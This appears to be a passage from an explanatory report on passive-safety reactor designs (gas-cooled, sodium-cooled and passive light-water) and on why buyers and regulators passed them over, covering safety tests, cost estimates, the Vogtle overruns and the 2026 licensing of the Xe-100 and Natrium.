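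GRS follows the IAEA's advice and does not call HTR-PM an "inherently safe reactor". The tests covered the loss of pumps and electricity, but accidents can start in other ways.

### The metal-fuelled sodium reactor

A fast reactor has no moderator, so its neutrons stay fast. It needs a coolant that hardly slows them, and most designs use liquid sodium. In the designs discussed here, the core sits in a large pool of sodium, which warms slowly if cooling fails. Sodium boils at about 900°C, well above the reactor's working temperature of around 500°C.

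The fuel is a metal alloy instead of the usual ceramic oxide. As it heats, it expands, mainly along the length of the rod. Its atoms move slightly further apart, so a neutron is more likely to leave the core without splitting one. The structure holding the fuel also expands, which moves the rods apart. Both effects reduce reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, so the power falls.

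General Electric used this principle in PRISM, a design whose modules would each produce 155 megawatts of electricity. If normal cooling failed and the control rods did not insert, the power would settle at a low level, and heat would pass through the vessel wall to air rising naturally around it. Lyman calls General Electric's statement that the reactor "simply shuts itself down" misleading, because the chain reaction would continue at that low level until operators inserted the rods.

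### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

Argonne National Laboratory tested the idea on Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, which produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 of electricity. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests on 3 April 1986. Both began at full power, and the staff disabled the automatic shutdown that would normally have stopped the reactor.

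In the first test, the operators cut power to the main pumps to simulate the loss of both outside power and the diesel generators. The pumps slowed to a stop in about 95 seconds, while a battery powered a small auxiliary pump. Core temperatures rose for about a minute and a half, then fell as the fission power dropped.

The normal limit for fuel temperature in such an event was 715°C. The staff knew beforehand that this test would need a higher limit, and they based it on furnace experiments and on a fuel assembly that they kept hot in the reactor until it failed. That failure released some gas but did no other harm. The fuel in the April test did exceed the original limit, as Lyman points out, but it was not damaged.

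In the second test, the staff stopped the flow of sodium that carries heat from the pool to the steam generator. They also prevented the emergency coolers from opening when the pool passed 332°C. The warming pool reduced the reactor's power, and the hottest parts of the core cooled from the start. Neither test damaged the reactor. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* attributes the result mainly to the metal fuel.

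Lyman objects that the test conditions were too favourable. The pumps would naturally have stopped in about 50 seconds, and a slower stop gives the fuel and core structure more time to expand before the sodium overheats. The auxiliary pump had a battery, whereas Fukushima lost nearly all its batteries. None of the tests combined full power, a natural pump stop and no auxiliary pump.

Planchon and colleagues explain that the staff had upgraded the controls to keep each pump connected to its motor and generator, whose momentum kept it turning for longer. In other tests, the staff slowed the pumps electronically to imitate the heavier machinery that a new plant could have. That is a fair answer if the new plant has such machinery, but the plant's safety then depends on moving parts.

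The engineers also calculated that a control rod moving out of the core during the first test could easily outweigh the effect of expansion. So they cut the power to the motors that move the rods, and kept a special automatic shutdown ready in case the core got too hot. The tests are good evidence that this reactor could survive a loss of cooling, but they don't show how it would respond to a sudden increase in reactivity.

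### What the 1992 assessment could compare

The National Research Council asked vendors for the core damage frequency of each design, which is the estimated chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the fuel. American utilities wanted new plants to stay below 10 in a million. The vendors of seven of the ten designs answered as follows:

| Design | Type | Vendor's core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|
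| System 80+ | Large conventional light-water | 0.6 in a million |
| ABWR | Large conventional light-water | Below 1 in a million |
| AP-600 | Light-water with passive safety | 1 to 4 in a million |
| SBWR | Light-water with passive safety | Goal of below 10 in a million |
| PIUS | Light-water in a borated pool | No credible sequence found |
| MHTGR | Modular gas-cooled | No fuel failures found down to 0.01 in a million |
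| PRISM | Sodium-cooled with metal fuel | Not yet determined |

These figures favor the conventional System 80+ over the passive AP-600, but they are not reliable enough to show that it was safer. The committee did not check them, and the figures left out events like earthquakes and floods, which later caused the Fukushima accident. Most of the designs were incomplete, and nobody had enough data on how often their components would fail. The committee concluded that it could not make any meaningful quantitative comparison of their safety.

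The committee also held that passive features alone do not make a reactor safer. An earthquake, a design error or a manufacturing defect can disable a passive system, and inspectors may have trouble finding the fault. The committee therefore wanted to keep several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, and it was not convinced that the modular gas-cooled reactor could do without the containment building as one of them.

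The committee expected all the new designs to be safer than existing plants if they met their goals. It also saw a less obvious benefit in simplicity. Westinghouse, the vendor of the AP-600, expected a passive plant to need 60% fewer valves and 35% fewer large pumps than a conventional plant of the same size. The committee thought, reasonably after Three Mile Island, that making a plant easier for operators to understand and monitor might add as much safety as the other improvements.

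Nearly thirty years later, Lyman also had to rely on qualitative judgements, because the newer designs still lacked safety studies as rigorous as those for light-water reactors. He found little evidence that the newer designs would be significantly safer than light-water reactors, and he thought sodium-cooled reactors started at a disadvantage. His review came out before the HTR-PM tests, which answer some of his doubts about gas-cooled reactors, but most of his objections concern other kinds of accident.

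### Graphite, air and water

A gas-cooled reactor avoids the boiling and hydrogen explosions that threaten a light-water plant, but it contains a large amount of hot graphite, which reacts with air and steam. Weinberg and his co-authors liked the design but conceded that an earthquake, explosion or attack might break the reactor open and let the fuel burn in air.

Specialists disagree about whether reactor-grade graphite can keep burning by itself. Lyman cites both researchers who consider this physically impossible and the French safety institute IRSN, which could not rule out a graphite fire. GRS considers it relatively unlikely that a significant amount of air would enter early in an accident, because the helium circuit would have to leak in two places at once, creating a draught as in a chimney.

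Water could leak in from the steam generator, where the pressure is higher than in the helium circuit. It would corrode the graphite and, by slowing neutrons, increase reactivity. HTR-PM's designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and gave operators the means to isolate and depressurize it. These are added safeguards against a hazard that the choice of graphite and steam created. Because water reacts with hot graphite, operators also cannot pump it into the core in an emergency, whereas a fire engine could save PIUS by refilling its pool.

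### Dependence on fuel quality

The gas-cooled reactor also shifts part of the responsibility for safety from the power station to the fuel factory. For some properties, fewer than one fuel particle in 100,000 is allowed to be defective. German manufacturers came close, with about 100 defects in 3.3 million particles. American fuel released fission gases at 1,000 times the German rate during normal operation, and Lyman reports that researchers attribute this mainly to its higher defect rate. A fuel supplier's mistake could therefore remove much of the protection of an otherwise sound reactor.

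Even well-made particles leak radioactive material if they get hot enough. The 1992 assessment cited preliminary tests in which the coatings showed essentially no failures below 1,800°C, but it warned that longer exposure needed more study. Later American tests supported that caution. At 1,600°C, one fuel sample released close to 10% of its strontium-90, and some samples released nearly 1% of their caesium. Caesium releases reached 10% at 1,700°C. Fuel made for HTR-PM did better at around 1,600°C but released more than 5% of its caesium at 1,770°C.

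Lyman compares such figures with Fukushima, where a few per cent of the caesium in the cores escaped. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since material that leaves the particles still has to get through the surrounding graphite, the reactor vessel and the building. But it shows why the temperature limit matters.

Operators also need to know how hot the fuel gets, and at the AVR they badly underestimated it. They calculated a maximum of 1,070°C. To check, they sent test balls through the core, each containing wires that melted at different temperatures, up to 1,280°C. In a significant number of balls, every wire melted. The actual peak was therefore at least 200 degrees higher than calculated, and a later estimate put it at 1,420°C. With a similar error, an accident calculation could fail to show that the fuel would pass 1,600°C.

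### Sodium fires and positive void coefficients

Sodium avoids the hazard of high pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium fire in 1995, stayed shut for most of the next two decades and never returned to regular service. Designers deal with these risks by adding equipment that a light-water reactor doesn't need. They install leak detectors, fire suppression and a second vessel around the reactor vessel. They also put an extra loop of sodium between the reactor and the steam generator, so that a leak in the generator cannot bring radioactive sodium into contact with water.

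Boiling is potentially more serious. In a light-water reactor, bubbles in the water reduce its ability to slow neutrons, so the power usually falls. Bubbles in sodium have two opposing effects. More neutrons escape, which reduces the power, but the remaining neutrons lose less energy in collisions and cause more fission, especially in plutonium. In a large core, the second effect is usually larger. The reactor then has a positive void coefficient, meaning boiling increases its power and causes more boiling. A positive void coefficient also contributed to the Chernobyl disaster, though that reactor was of a quite different type.

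EBR-II had a negative void coefficient because it was small and used uranium. PRISM's is positive, so the success of the 1986 tests does not automatically carry over to it. Lyman cites a 1994 Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysis of an accident in which all of PRISM's pumps stop abruptly and the control rods fail to go in. Sodium would boil on a large scale after about 14 seconds. By 26 seconds, the power would have tripled and the centre of the fuel would be hot enough to melt. A modular gas-cooled reactor has many hours before its fuel reaches its limit, which is a strong reason to think its safety case is better.

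Melting is also more dangerous in a fast reactor. When light-water fuel collapses into a compact mass, it loses the water that slowed its neutrons, which tends to stop the chain reaction. A fast reactor doesn't need slow neutrons, so compacting its fuel can make the reaction surge. An early method for calculating the size of the resulting explosion, applied to reactors such as EBR-II, gave the equivalent of several hundred pounds of high explosive.

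The designers reply that such accidents are extremely unlikely, since the sodium would first have to heat up by about 400 degrees. Flywheels can keep the coolant moving for a while after the pumps lose power, and PRISM has mechanical stops that limit how far the control rods can move out. In the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a similar probability argument for another sodium-cooled reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee. But PRISM's safety in these accidents depends on the flywheels and stops as well as the expansion of its fuel.

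The 1992 assessment mentions a more fundamental remedy, a wider and flatter core, which would let more neutrons escape and could eliminate the positive void coefficient. But the vessel would no longer fit on a railway wagon, so workers would have to build it on site instead of in a factory. Lyman explains that a core that loses more neutrons also needs stronger control rods at the start of each fuel cycle, so power would surge more if a rod were accidentally ejected.

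## Why did buyers and regulators pass the safer reactors over?

In 1992, a National Research Council committee compared ten reactor designs and named safety and cost as the most important characteristics of a future reactor. Because it had no reliable way to compare the designs on safety, it treated their safety benefits as about equal. It rated the large conventional light-water reactors and the two mid-sized ones with passive safety highest. The committee saw little American market for PIUS or the modular gas-cooled reactor, and it thought a sodium-cooled reactor might compete only if uranium ran short.

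With safety out of the comparison, a design's price, small output, licensing difficulty, and unfamiliarity to utilities could still count against it. These obstacles overlap, since a long licensing review also costs money. But some designs cleared one and still failed, which helps separate the causes.

### Cost per kilowatt

Vendors gave the committee an overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant, excluding interest during construction. They also estimated what the electricity would cost over several decades.

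| Design | Type | Overnight cost (1989 dollars per kilowatt) | Electricity (1989 cents per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | Large conventional light-water | 940 to 1,190 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| AP-600 | Light-water with passive safety | 1,300 | 3.9 |
| PIUS | Light-water in a borated pool | 1,400 | 4.0 |
| MHTGR | Modular gas-cooled | 2,000 | 5.2 |
| PRISM | Sodium-cooled with metal fuel | 1,000 to 1,375 | 3.1 to 5.1 |

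The MHTGR figures are in 1988 dollars and assume that the vendor has already built several plants.

The committee did not check these numbers, and some look optimistic. PRISM was one of the least developed designs, yet its range starts almost as low as the ABWR's. The Canadian vendor of a heavy-water reactor quoted $1,713, more than any vendor of a light-water design. The committee pointed out that this company had already built similar plants, so it could base its estimate on actual costs.

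The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, made its own estimates, and the committee trusted these more. EPRI thought the true cost could fall between 30% below and 80% above each estimate, which gives the ranges in the third column.

| Type | Overnight cost (1988 dollars per kilowatt) | Range | Fixed running cost (1988 dollars per kilowatt per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large conventional light-water | 1,300 | 910 to 2,340 | 61.1 |
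| Mid-sized light-water with passive safety | 1,475 | 1,033 to 2,655 | 72.7 |
| Gas-cooled and sodium-cooled | 1,725 | 1,208 to 3,105 | 75.5 |

The central estimates were that a passive light-water reactor would cost 13% more to build than a conventional one, and a gas-cooled or sodium-cooled reactor 33% more. The ranges around these estimates overlap so much that the gas-cooled plant could have turned out cheaper. But a utility could reasonably believe the ranking even if it distrusted the figures, because an error in the price of labour or concrete would have moved all three estimates together, and the unfamiliar designs were more likely to run into unexpected costs.

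Redesign might have closed part of the gap. In 1990 the designers of the gas-cooled reactor reported that four modules of a new version would produce about 690 megawatts instead of 540, at a cost they considered competitive with the AP-600. The committee had not analysed this version and took the change mainly as a sign of how uncertain all the projections were.

Utilities could also choose not to buy a reactor. Their 1990 requirements called for a new nuclear plant to be 10% cheaper than non-nuclear alternatives after ten years and 20% cheaper after thirty.

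### Output and the AP600

A large reactor costs less per kilowatt than a small one, which engineers call an economy of scale. If doubling a plant's output raises its total cost by 60%, for example, each kilowatt costs 20% less.

The American record only partly supports the idea that larger reactors cost less per kilowatt. Gillespie and colleagues cite a government analysis which found that they did if construction time stayed the same. In practice, larger reactors took so much longer to build that they cost more. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) argues that reactors of any size can become cheaper under the right conditions, as aircraft and solar panels did. But in the 1980s and 1990s, designers who wanted to cut costs mostly tried to raise output.

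Relying on passive cooling limited the gas-cooled reactor's power. Samanta, Diamond and Horak (2020) explain in *Regulatory history of non-light-water reactors in the U.S.* that a solid cylindrical core had to stay at about 200 megawatts of heat to keep its fuel below the damage limit. The designers expected such a reactor to be uneconomic for electricity, so they arranged the fuel in a ring around a centre of plain graphite, which allowed a larger core and more power.

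Westinghouse's AP-600 (later written AP600) was well below any such limit. Work by General Electric and Westinghouse had already suggested that gravity could cool a plant of 900 to 1,000 megawatts. The chairman of the utilities' steering committee called the choice of 600 megawatts "more or less arbitrary". Some utilities had asked for a plant of about that size, and the planners also wanted to keep the passive design from competing directly with the large conventional ones.

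Westinghouse took the smaller design, the AP600, through the whole American approval process, but no utility ever ordered one. The company applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in June 1992 and received final design approval in September 1998 (Travers, 1999, *Final Rule -- AP600 Design Certification*). The NRC certified the design in December 1999, its third certification under a new process for standard designs (NRC, 1999).

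American utilities ordered no reactors of any kind in the 1990s, so the safer designs' failure to sell there doesn't show that buyers preferred less safe ones. The NRC had already certified two large conventional designs, the ABWR and the System 80+, and those found no American buyers either. Japan is a fairer test because a utility there did want new reactors. Tokyo Electric Power decided in 1989 to build two ABWRs and started the first in 1996. It was choosing a large conventional design, which also had the lowest quoted cost in the 1992 assessment.

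In *The AP1000 Reactor Nuclear Renaissance Option* (2003), Regis Matzie, Westinghouse's chief technology officer, reported that the company had spent about $500 million designing and testing the passive AP600, and that the NRC's review had taken 110 staff-years and more than 380 meetings. But many states had opened their electricity markets to competition, and Westinghouse needed a lower price. It raised the output to about 1,100 megawatts. To reuse most of the test results and much of the safety case, it fitted the larger equipment into the space the AP600 had allowed and kept as many proven components as possible.

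Westinghouse offered the larger design, the AP1000, at $1,000 to $1,200 per kilowatt, roughly 40 to 50% below its 1989 estimate for the AP600 after adjusting for inflation. Westinghouse also estimated the AP1000's core damage frequency at 0.3 in a million, compared with 1 to 4 in a million for the early AP600 design. If these figures were right, the AP600 had given up output unnecessarily, and its small size had added little safety.

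### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to subsidise a handful of new reactors. According to the Cato Institute (2025), the government assumed that the new designs would be competitive but that utilities would want to see this demonstrated before ordering. In 2013 construction began on two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

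By May 2023 Vogtle was seven years late and $17 billion over budget (Fortune, 2023). Matzie had promised 36 months from first concrete to fuel loading, but Vogtle's first new unit took more than nine years. Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction. Estimates of the total cost of the two units range from $32 billion to $35 billion or more (S&P Global, 2024), and RTO Insider puts the cost at about $15,000 per kilowatt. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than seven times the price Westinghouse offered in 2003.

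Customers paid most of Georgia Power's share of the overrun. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, state regulators let the company recover $7.56 billion of construction costs from customers, while the company and its parent's shareholders absorbed $2.63 billion. A typical household's monthly bill rose by $14.38.

V.C. Summer's owners abandoned their project in 2017, with one unit about 48% complete, according to S&P Global (2025). Customers were still paying off the debt eight years later. Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* (2025) reports that the state-owned utility Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield to take over the site in October 2025. Under Santee Cooper's published terms, Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion if it commits to finishing the reactors, and the utility would keep a target share of 25%.

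Passive safety was probably not the main reason for these overruns. France's Flamanville 3, a large light-water reactor that relies mostly on active safeguards, took 17 years from first concrete to first electricity and cost about four times its original estimate. China completed four AP1000s and went on to build more plants based on them. The American builders, by contrast, had a new design, new suppliers and a workforce that had not built a reactor in decades. They also kept changing the plant during construction, and the NRC approved nearly 200 licence amendments for Vogtle, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026).

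Later buyers can use what Vogtle's owners learned. In October 2026 the NRC wrote the applicable changes into the standard AP1000 certification, so new applicants need not seek approval for them again. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the cost could fall to about $6,000 per kilowatt by the seventh to ninth plant, according to RTO Insider. If so, Vogtle's owners and customers paid about $9,000 per kilowatt more than those later buyers would, or roughly $20 billion more for the two units. Tim Echols, one of Georgia's utility regulators, told S&P Global that the state had "paid the learning curve for all of America". He would vote for another reactor only if the federal government covered cost overruns.

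### Rules written around light water

The NRC developed its rules alongside light-water reactors, and nearly all of its experience was with them. A vendor of any other type had to work out which rules applied and what would serve the same purpose as those that didn't. When NRC staff reviewed General Electric's PRISM design between 1986 and 1994, they found eight areas in which it departed from light-water guidance. They were willing to consider every departure except the one concerning the control room and the equipment for shutting the reactor down from elsewhere. Samanta and colleagues report that once General Electric had revised the design, the staff saw no obvious obstacle to licensing it.

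The regulator had also made allowances for an unusual reactor before. It licensed Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, under research and development provisions that gave its owner more flexibility than owners of light-water plants had. The plant was later a less useful precedent because its licence had not required some of the documentation that a commercial reactor would need.

The demand for a first plant, a full-scale unit that demonstrates a new design, was a greater difficulty. The 1992 committee thought the NRC could certify the AP-600 and General Electric's similar SBWR without one, because they differed only moderately from existing reactors. But it still expected the first buyer to need federal money. It thought PIUS, the modular gas-cooled reactor and PRISM would probably need a first plant with federal support before certification, and that their certification might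 come a decade or more after that of the light-water designs.

This makes the reactor hard to sell, because utilities want a certified design with a known cost and the vendor can offer neither until someone has built the plant. The gas-cooled reactor's supporters estimated its remaining development cost at about $1 billion. Charging all of it to a single four-module plant of about 540 megawatts would add roughly $1,850 per kilowatt, nearly doubling the vendor's price. Spreading it over twenty plants would add about $90 per kilowatt, but no single utility could count on nineteen others to follow.

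Governments can pay for the first plant, but they may withdraw support before it is built. In 2005 Congress directed the Department of Energy to develop a prototype gas-cooled reactor that would supply industrial heat as well as electricity. In 2011 the department decided not to proceed to detailed design, so the NRC never received a licence application. *Moving Advanced Nuclear Energy Systems to Global Deployment* (Ferguson, 2015, for the Federation of American Scientists) estimated that governments might have to spend a few billion dollars or more to test the first small reactors commercially.

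### The containment dilemma

A conventional reactor sits inside a containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight building that holds back radioactive material if the core melts. The designers of the modular gas-cooled reactor wanted to leave it out because, they argued, the coated fuel particles would already hold that material, so the building would add cost and little safety. The Department of Energy told the NRC that nothing further could meaningfully reduce the public risk at a reasonable cost.

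The saving mattered to the commercial case. If the plant needed no containment and the emergency planning zone shrank to the site boundary, owners could build it in more places, including near factories that could use its heat. The committee agreed that this could make the reactor more competitive. It would have been one of the few ways for a buyer to earn money from the extra safety.

But the committee still wanted a containment, and a conventional one would have raised the cost of a reactor that was already the most expensive of the ten. It might also have interfered with the passive cooling, the safety feature that distinguished the design, by closing the reactor off from its surroundings.

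The department had also made its position harder to defend by planning a containment for another version of the same reactor, which it was considering for producing nuclear weapons material. It explained that the military programme could not wait for the tests needed to justify omitting the containment, and it also cited differences in the fuel and a wish to keep the plant flexible for other missions. These were practical reasons, but they confirmed that the evidence for the commercial design was incomplete.

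The committee's caution was reasonable given what it knew. It wanted proof that factories could make billions of fuel particles to a very high standard, and Oak Ridge did not expect data confirming the fuel's performance before 1994. Still, the design loses much of its commercial appeal if a buyer has to pay for both the safer fuel and the building the fuel was meant to replace.

### Experience with light water and with its rivals

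A utility buying a light-water reactor in 1992 could hire trained staff, use existing suppliers and adapt procedures from plants already running. It could also check a vendor's promises against decades of records. The committee counted these as advantages of mature technology. It acknowledged that its recommendations might lock the United States into light-water reactors for another twenty years or more.

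Helium-cooled reactors had poor operating records. The 330-megawatt Fort St. Vrain plant entered commercial operation in 1979. Its helium circulators performed badly, so it produced much less electricity than it should have. When its owner shut it down to repair two stuck control rods, workers found cracks in the steam pipework, and the plant never restarted.

Germany's THTR-300, a 300-megawatt reactor fuelled with graphite balls, closed in 1989 after producing about 3 billion kilowatt-hours, equal to only 14 months at full power. The balls caused more friction than expected, but money and regulation also contributed. The owners faced the end of their fuel supply, uncertain storage for used fuel, possible new licensing requirements and a higher estimated cost of dismantling the plant. They asked the government to take on more of the burden and closed the reactor when it did not.

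These failures provide little evidence about passive cooling. Both plants were much larger than the later modules and used different engineering, and the worst problems at Fort St. Vrain were in its machinery, not its coated fuel. The committee wrote that much of the experience with gas-cooled reactors was irrelevant to the technical uncertainties of the modular design, yet it cited their lack of commercial success as one reason to expect few sales. This was a sensible forecast of buyers' behaviour, since a utility manager would remember the closures and had no operating modular plant to compare with them.

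Sodium-cooled reactors lost their main American programme for political reasons. Argonne National Laboratory was developing the Integral Fast Reactor, which combined the metal fuel tested in EBR-II with equipment for recycling the fuel on site. The 1992 committee gave sodium-cooled reactors the highest priority for long-term development, mainly because they could make uranium supplies last longer. But uranium was cheap, and opponents worried that recycling would encourage other countries to separate plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Congress ended the programme in 1994, before any utility had to decide whether to buy the reactor, and Argonne shut EBR-II down that September.

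South Africa's Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR) came closer to being a commercial product. The state electricity company, Eskom, began the project in the 1990s, using German technology. By 2010 the project had cost about 9 billion rand, mostly public money, and the government expected it to need at least 30 billion more. The project had no customer and no long-term private investor, so the government stopped funding it.

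The AP1000 has since gained some of the advantages that older designs once had. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024) reports that utilities now value a design that has already been built and has a supply chain and a workforce. Vogtle's overruns showed that an AP1000 could cost more than planned, but completing the plant also made the design less risky for later buyers.

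### How much each cause mattered

Experience mattered a great deal, even in the choice between the AP-600 and PIUS, which both used ordinary water. Their vendors promised about the same output, and PIUS would cost only 8% more to build. Yet the committee placed the AP-600 in its top group and saw no near-term market for PIUS. The AP-600 had a familiar core and mostly familiar components, whereas engineers had demonstrated PIUS only in laboratory experiments.

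Size seems to have mattered too, since the AP600 found no buyers and the larger AP1000 did. This comparison is less conclusive because, by the time utilities ordered the AP1000, the federal government was offering subsidies, and gas prices and climate policy had made nuclear power more attractive.

Licensing is less convincing as an independent cause. The NRC certified the AP600, saw no obvious obstacle to PRISM, and settled the outstanding questions about a construction permit for the sodium-cooled reactor at Clinch River, but neither owners nor the government completed any of these plants. NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists licences for eight new reactors, all light-water designs with passive safety. Utilities have built only the two at Vogtle.

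The modular gas-cooled reactor is the main exception, because the containment question affected both its cost and its cooling. Even for that reactor, the NRC had not made a final decision by 1992. Licensing probably hurt the safer designs mainly by adding years and expense before the first sale, which made the cost and first-plant problems worse.

### The buyer's sum

Even a utility that was certain the gas-cooled reactor was safer would have had to decide whether the improvement was worth the price. The following calculation is an illustration in 1988 dollars.

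EPRI estimated that the gas-cooled reactor would cost $425 per kilowatt more than the large conventional one, or $425 million more for a 1-gigawatt plant. If interest and repayment come to 10% a year, the buyer pays about $42 million more each year for the safer design.

The yearly value of avoiding an accident is its probability multiplied by its cost. The utilities' own requirements limited core damage to one chance in 100,000 per reactor per year. If every such event cost $100 billion and the safer reactor removed the risk completely, the benefit would be $100 billion divided by 100,000, or $1 million a year. The buyer would be paying about 42 times that for the added safety.

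Both assumptions favour the safer design. A containment can keep a melted core from doing much harm outside the plant, as it did at Three Mile Island. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate of Fukushima's cost is roughly $100 billion in 1988 dollars, but that accident involved three reactors.

The estimated benefit is larger if it is based on the historical accident rate. Power reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, caused damage on the assumed scale. Five reactor cores melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

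| Assumed yearly chance of a $100 billion accident | Source of the figure | Yearly benefit of removing it | Share of the $42 million premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Utilities' limit for new reactors | $1 million | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Two very costly accidents | $10 million | 24% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Five melted cores | $25 million | 59% |

The last row is too generous, because it includes a $100 billion cost for Three Mile Island and for each of the three Fukushima cores. The historical rate also includes a Soviet design that no American utility could have bought. But vendors' calculated rates left out earthquakes and floods, so the true figure for a new conventional reactor may lie between the first two rows.

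The buyer would break even only if the yearly risk of an accident were about 1 in 2,400, or if the risk were at the utilities' limit and an accident cost more than $4 trillion. By EPRI's figures, fixed running costs alone would add another $14 million a year for the gas-cooled plant. The passive light-water reactor comes much closer to breaking even. It costs an extra $175 million to build, or $17.5 million a year, and about $12 million a year more in fixed running costs, for a total of roughly $29 million a year, which is still above the benefit in every row.

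An accident anywhere can lead governments to close undamaged plants, as Japan did after 2011. The sum leaves out those losses, which might have given a buyer another reason to pay the premium. The premium estimate could also be wrong by hundreds of dollars per kilowatt in either direction. But with these central figures, even a buyer who counted all the damage to other people would have chosen the conventional reactor, so passing over the safer designs was not necessarily a market failure.

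An ordinary utility had still less reason to pay, because the Price-Anderson Act limited its liability. When Congress renewed the law in 1988, it required each reactor's owner to carry private insurance and to contribute up to $63 million per reactor after a serious accident at any American plant. Together these came to about $7 billion. Victims would bear any losses above that amount unless Congress voted to compensate them.

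In a $100 billion accident, the liability limit means the industry pays only $7 billion, or 7% of the damage. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, avoiding that payment is worth $70,000 a year to all owners and insurers together. Avoiding its own $63 million contribution is worth only $630 a year to the reactor's owner. The possible loss of its plant gives the owner a stronger reason to care about safety. Replacing a conventional 1-gigawatt reactor would cost $1.3 billion, and cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. Even at the historical rate of one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, avoiding both losses is worth less than $600,000 a year.

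Buying the safer reactor would not exempt a utility from paying into the shared fund either. If a conventional reactor melted down elsewhere in the country, the utility would still owe up to $63 million for each reactor it owned.

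## Why are some of these reactors being licensed now?

On 9 November 2026 the NRC approved a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. It was the NRC's first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). The reactors are Xe-100s, from the American company X-energy, and use the same kind of graphite fuel balls as China's HTR-PM.

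The main change since utilities passed over the modular gas-cooled reactor is that the federal government has agreed to pay up to half the cost of a first plant. There are also new customers, such as chemical companies and data centre owners, that may have more use for a small, very hot reactor than utilities did. There is much less evidence that buyers are now willing to pay for safety itself.

### From permit to power station

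The permit lets Dow build the plant, but Dow needs a separate licence to load fuel or operate it. Dow has not yet decided to build. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) (SMR means small modular reactor), Dow will probably consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. Construction could then begin later this decade, and the plant could start up early in the next.

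When Dow chose the site in May 2023, it expected to start building in 2026 and finish by the end of the decade, according to Nuclear News' *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. Start-up has since slipped to the early 2030s, and construction has not begun. Some of this delay may be worthwhile, because Dow wants to finish the design and line up suppliers before it commits most of the money, whereas Vogtle's builders kept changing their plant during construction.

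The NRC counts Dow's permit as its third for an advanced reactor in 2026. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, also applied for a permit for its Natrium plant in Wyoming. Natrium is a sodium-cooled fast reactor in the same family as PRISM, and would produce 345 megawatts, or up to 500 for short periods using heat stored in molten salt. According to Nuclear News' *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026), TerraPower announced at the end of April that it had officially begun construction. Natrium is therefore further along than the Xe-100, but neither design has produced electricity for sale.

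### Who pays for the first plant

X-energy and TerraPower are the main beneficiaries of the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which the Department of Energy set up to help pay for first plants. In December 2020 the department awarded X-energy about $1.2 billion to cover half of $2.4 billion in eligible costs. In August 2026 the company announced another $1 billion on the same terms. The federal total is now $2.115 billion, according to Benzinga's transcript of X-energy's earnings call.

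If X-energy and its partners match all of that, eligible spending will come to about $4.2 billion. The four reactors would produce 320 megawatts, so this is roughly $13,000 per kilowatt, not far below Vogtle's $15,000. But this figure is a poor guide to the price of the plant, because the money also pays for design, licensing and a fuel factory that will serve other customers, and the programme may not cover everything Dow has to spend. X-energy has not committed to a reliable figure, and it warns in its April 2026 share prospectus that its cost estimates have "limited fidelity" and may prove inaccurate.

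Private investors have also put money into X-energy. Amazon's climate fund led a $500 million investment in 2024, and the trading firm Jane Street led a $700 million one in 2025, according to Axios' *Advanced nuclear startup X-energy files for IPO* (2026). The IPO raised about $1 billion more.

This money lets X-energy develop the reactor, but it does not protect a customer whose plant runs over budget. X-energy plans to earn its income from licence fees, services and fuel, and does not intend to build or own plants. The owner of the first one would therefore carry much of the construction risk. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse took that risk themselves, which is how they persuaded utilities to buy light-water reactors.

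TerraPower's arrangements are closer to those turnkey contracts. Nuclear News' *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026) describes an agreement under which the South Korean builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction would build up to eight Natrium reactors with guarantees on price, completion and performance. The value of those guarantees will depend on their terms and on whether Hyundai can afford to honour them.

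The government has also tried to limit its own risk. Kairos Power, which is developing another advanced reactor in Tennessee, receives fixed payments only when it completes agreed milestones, according to Reuters' *US cost sharing thrusts next gen nuclear into construction phase* (2026). X-energy instead gets back half of what it spends on eligible work, and the Department of Energy has to approve each new budget period. X-energy had collected about $438 million by the end of 2025. It lists the loss of federal support among its main risks, with reason, since the same department dropped an earlier gas-cooled prototype in 2011, before detailed design.

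X-energy also built on older public programmes that did not lead to a commercial plant at the time. It traces its technology to South Africa's Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, which lost its government funding in 2010, and its fuel to decades of research by the US Department of Energy.

### What the customers have promised

X-energy says it has 144 reactors in prospect, with a combined output of more than 11,000 megawatts. That total depends on three customers taking up every reactor they have discussed.

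| Customer | Reactors | Commitment so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dow, United States | 4 | Construction permit, but no decision to build |
| Amazon, United States | About 64 | Options running to 2039; a first group of 4 planned in Washington state |
| Centrica, United Kingdom | 76 | Non-binding agreement; up to 12 planned at a first site |

None of these customers has made a final decision to invest, and Dow can end its agreements with X-energy at any time without giving a reason. Talen Energy, an American power company, has signed a non-binding letter of intent to study further plants.

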